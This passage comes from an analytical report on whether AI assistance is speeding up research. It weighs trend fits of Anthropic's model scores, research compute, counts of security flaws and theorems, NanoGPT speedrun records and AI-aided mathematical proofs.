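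At first, a jump and a change of slope produce nearly the same scores. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a change to 29 points a year in October 2025 would have put Anthropic 7 points above the old trend after six months, compared with 5.8 for a jump alone. That difference of about one point is too small to detect. After 12 months, the change of slope would give 14 extra points, while the jump would still give 5.8.

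Later data are better for distinguishing a single jump from an acceleration, but many of Anthropic's latest models are unreleased. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump at Mythos with no other change could explain the data from public models alone. Once METR added the internal models, that explanation no longer fit the data, and the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Internal models are imperfect evidence. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of those models with the same pretraining. Each scores 1.6 to 1.7 points from its public counterpart, about three weeks of progress at the new rate, so the two add little independent information. Anthropic may also build some models for special purposes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, gives scores on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's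 researchers: 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. The commentary suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, or too capable to release.

A jump combined with a change of slope is harder to rule out. In dprkay's fit of this kind, the new slope is about 1.6 times the old one. If AI assistance takes about ten weeks to affect results, the slope after that delay is 1.69 times the old one. Both estimates are below METR's 1.9 because the jump accounts for part of the rise. Under this reading, Anthropic would gain about 25 points a year from now on instead of 29, and the difference would take most of a year to show in the scores.

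Dprkay suggests that METR's finding about training compute is compatible with a jump from a larger model if Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the long-run trend implied and the Opus models released around the same time used less. The jump would then combine several months of ordinary growth in one model.

The Opus models caught up quickly afterwards. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's trend line rises by 34.8 points a year and would soon cross the Mythos line if both continued. One explanation is distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. This kind of catching up ends when the smaller model gets close to the larger one, so the rate for Opus models alone probably overstates the pace Anthropic can sustain.

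### The share that belongs to research compute

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes the 80% attributed to AI. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not research compute.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

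labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

The result depends on how much compute Anthropic added. The table shows the split under the same formula when AI makes labour four times as productive.

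| Extra growth in research compute | Share of the combined gain due to labour |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 81% |
| 2 times | 71% |
| 4 times | 55% |

Tadepalli infers the amount of additional compute from what would be profitable, not from records of Anthropic's spending. The inference assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, which is doubtful when chips are scarce and more would have to come from training or from customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports Tadepalli's reply that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of the amount. The same summary quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's interviews who felt limited by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code. This suggests that compute mattered, but it could equally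 mean that Anthropic had not added enough.

The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic expanded research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither increase would have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. If Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway, compute is a separate cause. The company did have more money to spend. The 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI's.

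For predicting the pace, how the speed-up actually divides between labour and compute matters more than how credit for it is assigned. If research compute grew as fast as labour productivity, Cotra's calculation requires a labour speed-up of only 2 to 3, rather than 4 to 9. Davidson's argument about bottlenecks would also be much weaker, because it assumes that only labour had accelerated. Anthropic would have shown that research speeds up when both inputs grow, which nobody disputes. We still wouldn't know whether labour alone can keep speeding it up.

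### Telling a change of slope from shrinking intervals

METR's estimate compares two average rates. A ratio of 1.9 over the first year could result from either a single rise in the rate or a rate that kept rising.

At 29 points a year, a gain of 5 points takes about 63 days. If the slope has changed and then stays constant, each later 5-point gain would also take about 63 days. If the intervals are shrinking, each gain would take less time than the one before, say 10% less.

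| Time from now | Total gain, constant rate | Total gain, shrinking intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.5 points | About 16 points |
| 12 months | 29 points | About 41 points |

Six months of data could not distinguish the two, because the gap would be less than 2 points, which is about the uncertainty in one model's score. After a year, the gap would be 12 points and obvious. The comparison has to include internal models and date each one by when Anthropic finished training it, because a pause in public releases would otherwise look like a slowdown. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until January will also lengthen one interval for reasons unrelated to research speed.

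The rate may already have risen more than once. Dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. Repeated increases like these would shorten the intervals between advances. Anthropic's successive estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, followed by METR's 1.9, also fit a rising rate. But they are based on overlapping data and different sets of models, and dprkay warns that the whole pattern could be noise.

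OpenAI's index scores offer a separate test of nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning early, so if nostalgebraist is right, its scores should not show a second lasting break. They should show one if AI assistance is now the main cause of acceleration, once OpenAI's researchers rely on AI as much as Anthropic's do. METR found no industry-wide break in the index in early 2026, which favours nostalgebraist so far, though OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster.

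Repeating METR's randomised experiment with each new model would show whether the labour speed-up is growing fast enough to keep progress at the new rate. In the earlier example, the speed-up has to quadruple every year. A gain of 1.8 times in four months, if it continued, would be more than fivefold a year, which is enough to shorten the intervals. One pilot on one easily measured task cannot establish that the speed-up is growing this fast, particularly since people still do much of the less measurable work. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on less measurable tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run.

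Records of research compute would test Tadepalli's explanation, and Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing power. If growth in Anthropic's research compute returned to its earlier rate while its scores kept rising at 29 points a year, labour would be the likelier cause. Anthropic could also run an experiment in which research teams get the same fixed compute budget, with some randomly assigned the newest models and others models from a year earlier.

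## Dated discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and security

New theorems, faster algorithms and reports of software flaws have public dates, so researchers can count them directly. In August 2026, METR collected all such data it could find. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp acceleration in security, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in how fast algorithms improve.

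AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when the effects of AI might first become visible. METR calls the results "very loose observations" and warns that some mistakes probably remain. The data also exclude discoveries that AI companies kept private.

### Security flaws

The table shows how many vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit, became known in four sets of software. The last column converts the 2026 count to a yearly rate and divides it by the 2025 total.

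| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR confirmed that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 entries mention AI. People don't always say how they found a flaw, so AI's true share could be larger.

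The danger from software vulnerabilities has not risen as fast as the number recorded. The security company VulnCheck recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. That gap may narrow, since attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the 21 other flaws.

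The acceleration could also be temporary. Old software contains a limited stock of flaws that people missed, and a better tool can find many of them within months. Spending also affects the pace of discovery. In April, Anthropic announced it would donate up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos Preview model to help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Microsoft publishes its fixes in monthly batches, so the dates are a poor guide to the spacing of discoveries.

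### Lists of open problems

Counts of mathematics papers are hard to interpret. The main preprint archive received 743 papers in combinatorics in July 2026, up from 377 in January. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no sign that the archive's papers each contained more theorems, figures or tables than before. More papers would still mean more results in total, but the additional results may not be important.

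METR also counted solutions to problems on five lists that mathematicians drew up in advance, so nobody could choose the problems after seeing the answers. AI had helped solve three of these problems by August 2026. Ben Green's list of 100 problems has one of the steadiest records, with 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In the eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, three more solutions appeared, one of which settled only half of its problem. At the earlier rate, three or more solutions would appear in eight months about 12% of the time by chance.

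The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a rise in solutions in 2024 and another in 2026. But the website that tracks the problems records when an entry's status changed, which can be decades after someone solved it. METR instead used the year of the paper each entry cites, and considers the result very weak evidence.

### No clear break in algorithms

None of METR's seven series on algorithms had a clear change of slope. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. A language model is credited in only one change to its main code, which made the program 0.6% faster. Four yearly releases of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, brought speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%.

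METR finds this puzzling. In January, researchers reported that a simple model had beaten the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that the public hears mostly about successes, a bias METR (2026) pointed out in July. Another is that AI companies have little reason to publish algorithms that would help their competitors. In that case, public data would be least informative about the discoveries that matter most for automated research.

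### The NanoGPT speedrun

One of the seven series, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a small version of pretraining. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28, and the shortest training time wins. The starting model had 124 million weights and took 45 minutes to train. In April, METR (2026) analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

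Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the times of many individual records. Combining the two sources gives the pace in each period:

| Period | Records | Training time | Months to halve the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 minutes to 180 seconds | 2 |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 57 | 180 to 86 seconds | 13 |
| March to October 2026 | Not counted | 86 to 39.9 seconds | 6 |
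| 28 October 2026 | 1 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | Six times as fast at once |

Training times fell far more slowly in the second period than in the first, even though contestants set records more often, at four a month compared with about 2.5. The number of records is therefore a misleading measure of the pace.

The records also came very unevenly. The 25th record used a software build dated 13 July 2025, so contestants set at most four records between January and that date. They then set at least 53 more by the end of March 2026, which is more than six a month. METR dates the return to regular progress to September 2025, when the record was around 170 seconds. The record time halved in about seven months and fell by slightly more than half in the next seven. The pace of these small improvements was therefore fairly steady for more than a year, although AI models improved greatly in that period.

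On 28 October, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a single method, which looks up short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, and gives the model hints based on them. At the pace of the previous seven months, the same gain would have taken about 16 months. Many of the earlier records in Brunborg's list had cut the time by only 1% or 2%.

Gains per record had shrunk much earlier. On a graph of training time against record number, with both scales logarithmic, the slope changes from about −0.80 to −0.53 near record 12. Before this change, doubling the number of records cut training time by 43%, and afterwards by 31%. Record 12 itself adopted FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, and made training 30% faster. The graph plots records by number rather than date, so the change in slope is not evidence that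 progress slowed in calendar time.

### Where the ideas came from

METR sorted the speedrun records by how deep the idea was and where it came from. A shallow record might only change a setting or install a newer library, while a breakthrough was new research that was widely adopted. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ones added a further factor of only 1.5. Techniques imported from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ones by 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

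AI agents set their first official record, number 32, in late 2025, cutting the training time by 1.2%. Records 60, 69 and 72 followed, each shared with a human contributor. METR classed all four as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records were too, and four cases are not enough to show a difference. One of the agents found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR had counted only one more AI record by August, although the shrinking gaps between the first four, of 28, 9 and 3 records, had looked like the start of an acceleration.

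The AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models work without human help on a version of the contest limited to optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's weights during training. According to its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, none reached the human record. Claude Fable 5 came closest, closing about 41% of the gap in its first day and 82% after almost nine days. GPT-5.5, which came out about seven weeks before Fable 5, closed 8% in a day.

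That is a large difference between models released so close together. METR has compared the cost of achieving the same gain with AI agents and with people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results on the speedrun underwhelming, but says newer models could change them.

### What a small problem can show about frontier research

The speedrun's goal and hardware never change, so its record times improve only through better software. Some of its ideas also work at much larger scale. Contestants invented the Muon optimizer for record 3, and it was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

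But many ideas may not transfer to frontier models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that these can be about a thousand times as large and that some methods matter far more at that scale. In two analyses METR cites, computing efficiency on this problem improved only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, far below Epoch AI's guess of about tenfold for frontier models. N-gram hints might help a large model less, because it has already learned most common sequences.

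Speedrun experiments also need unusually little compute and take only minutes, so agents hardly face the shortage of research compute that could slow them at an AI company. The public history omits failed attempts and how much computing power or human guidance the agents needed. Models may also have seen the winning ideas in their training data. The contest is therefore better for comparing agents under the same conditions than for estimating the pace of frontier research.

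### Six months in mathematics

The most famous mathematical results of 2026 came mostly after METR's August note.

| Announced | Result | Part AI played |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | An internal OpenAI model found the disproof |
| By July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Levent Alpöge found a counterexample with Claude Fable |
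| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" under an outside force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents found the proof in 88 hours |
| 6 October | The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is true | OpenAI released the proof with hundreds of other AI results |
| 20 November | The Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge and Claude found the proof together |

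The unit distance conjecture was about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof. The Jacobian conjecture was about which polynomial functions can be reversed by other polynomials. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check, but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

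The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a blow-up means speeds become infinite. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported OpenAI's proof and a dispute over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of work in total. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (Tao, November 2026) described the later proof, which needs no outside force.

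The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

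*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of his partnership with Claude. Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and worked out where to apply them. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, four days before the announcement. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge had discussed the timing with Anthropic's leadership. A company can therefore help choose when a discovery becomes public, even if the discovery itself is precisely dated.

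### Why the results came so close together

Chance is a poor explanation for how close together the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis solutions came. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by August 2026. These two were then solved within 73 days. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate of about one in 26 years, the chance of two or more in a given year would be about 0.07%. A rate estimated from one solution is uncertain, but even at three times that rate the chance would be only 0.6%.

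AI has sped up the solving of famous problems, but its mathematical ability isn't necessarily improving any faster than before. Suppose each generation of models can solve slightly harder problems than the last. Models weaker than human experts solve almost no open problems, because people have already solved the ones those models could. The first generation to surpass the experts can solve problems that have built up over decades. The number of solutions then rises suddenly, even if ability has improved at a constant rate.

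OpenAI's release of 6 October looks like such a backlog. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives a count of 377 results, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives 706 significant ones. Torres reports that most of the 377 came from a single prompt. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Alexander Dunn told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

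One discovery can also lead to another soon after, even if the models stay the same. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis, for example, begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

Companies' choice of targets also matters. Famous problems attract effort, and OpenAI could have used its 10,000 agents on something else. Companies seldom publicise famous problems their models fail to solve, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, accepts that earlier results might have come from famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. He considers the Riemann hypothesis different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Naming it in advance rules out choosing the example afterwards, but also makes the problem a more attractive target.

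The proof surprised forecasters. One week earlier, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for a solution in 2035. Superforecasters, people with strong track records in prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026, according to Williams. Their surprise shows that they had underestimated AI's mathematical ability, but not whether that ability was growing steadily or speeding up.

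Later results should help distinguish between these explanations. If current models are working through a backlog, solutions should become rarer until a new generation of models produces another batch. If ability is accelerating, models should solve much harder problems at shorter intervals without a matching rise in spending.

### Patel's argument that AI research comes next

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved one of the Clay Institute's problems in 2026. He expects AI research to follow the same course, and now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

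Critics of AI mathematics point out that models prove theorems but rarely ask deep questions or create new theories. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method trains a better model. A machine that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more useful to an AI company than to mathematicians. Patel gives the transformer as an example. Researchers knew its main technique before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

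The argument requires AI research to have goals that a computer can score. Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that a model cannot exploit. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies by suggesting measures such as pretraining loss, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel adds that methods developed for one task often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for instance, and it later proved useful for generating text and images.

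Pretraining loss is an incomplete goal, however, because it does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning. Testing a new training method also uses research compute, which a proof does not require.

METR's findings on algorithms are a more direct problem for Patel's argument. Training speed and solver speed are easy to score and resemble AI research more closely than number theory does, yet METR saw no clear acceleration in them by August, so being easy to check was evidently not enough to produce one. Secrecy could explain the difference, and METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled supports this, but outsiders cannot see the discoveries.

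### Tasks without a clear test of success

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The result suggests that success on well-defined problems does not yet carry over to choosing a worthwhile question, designing a study and judging its results.

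A single round of rejections shows that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Open-ended work could be improving at the same speed from a lower starting point, or barely improving. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models, which would provide the dated results needed to tell which.

The disagreement with Patel depends on how much of AI research people can turn into problems with reliable scores. If they can do this for nearly all of it, a model's weakness in open-ended work would barely slow research. If even a small part still needs human judgement at the old speed, that part will limit the pace, however quickly agents solve the rest. Mathematics might run into a similar limit. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes, but does not predict, a scenario in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics and mathematical progress still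 stalls.
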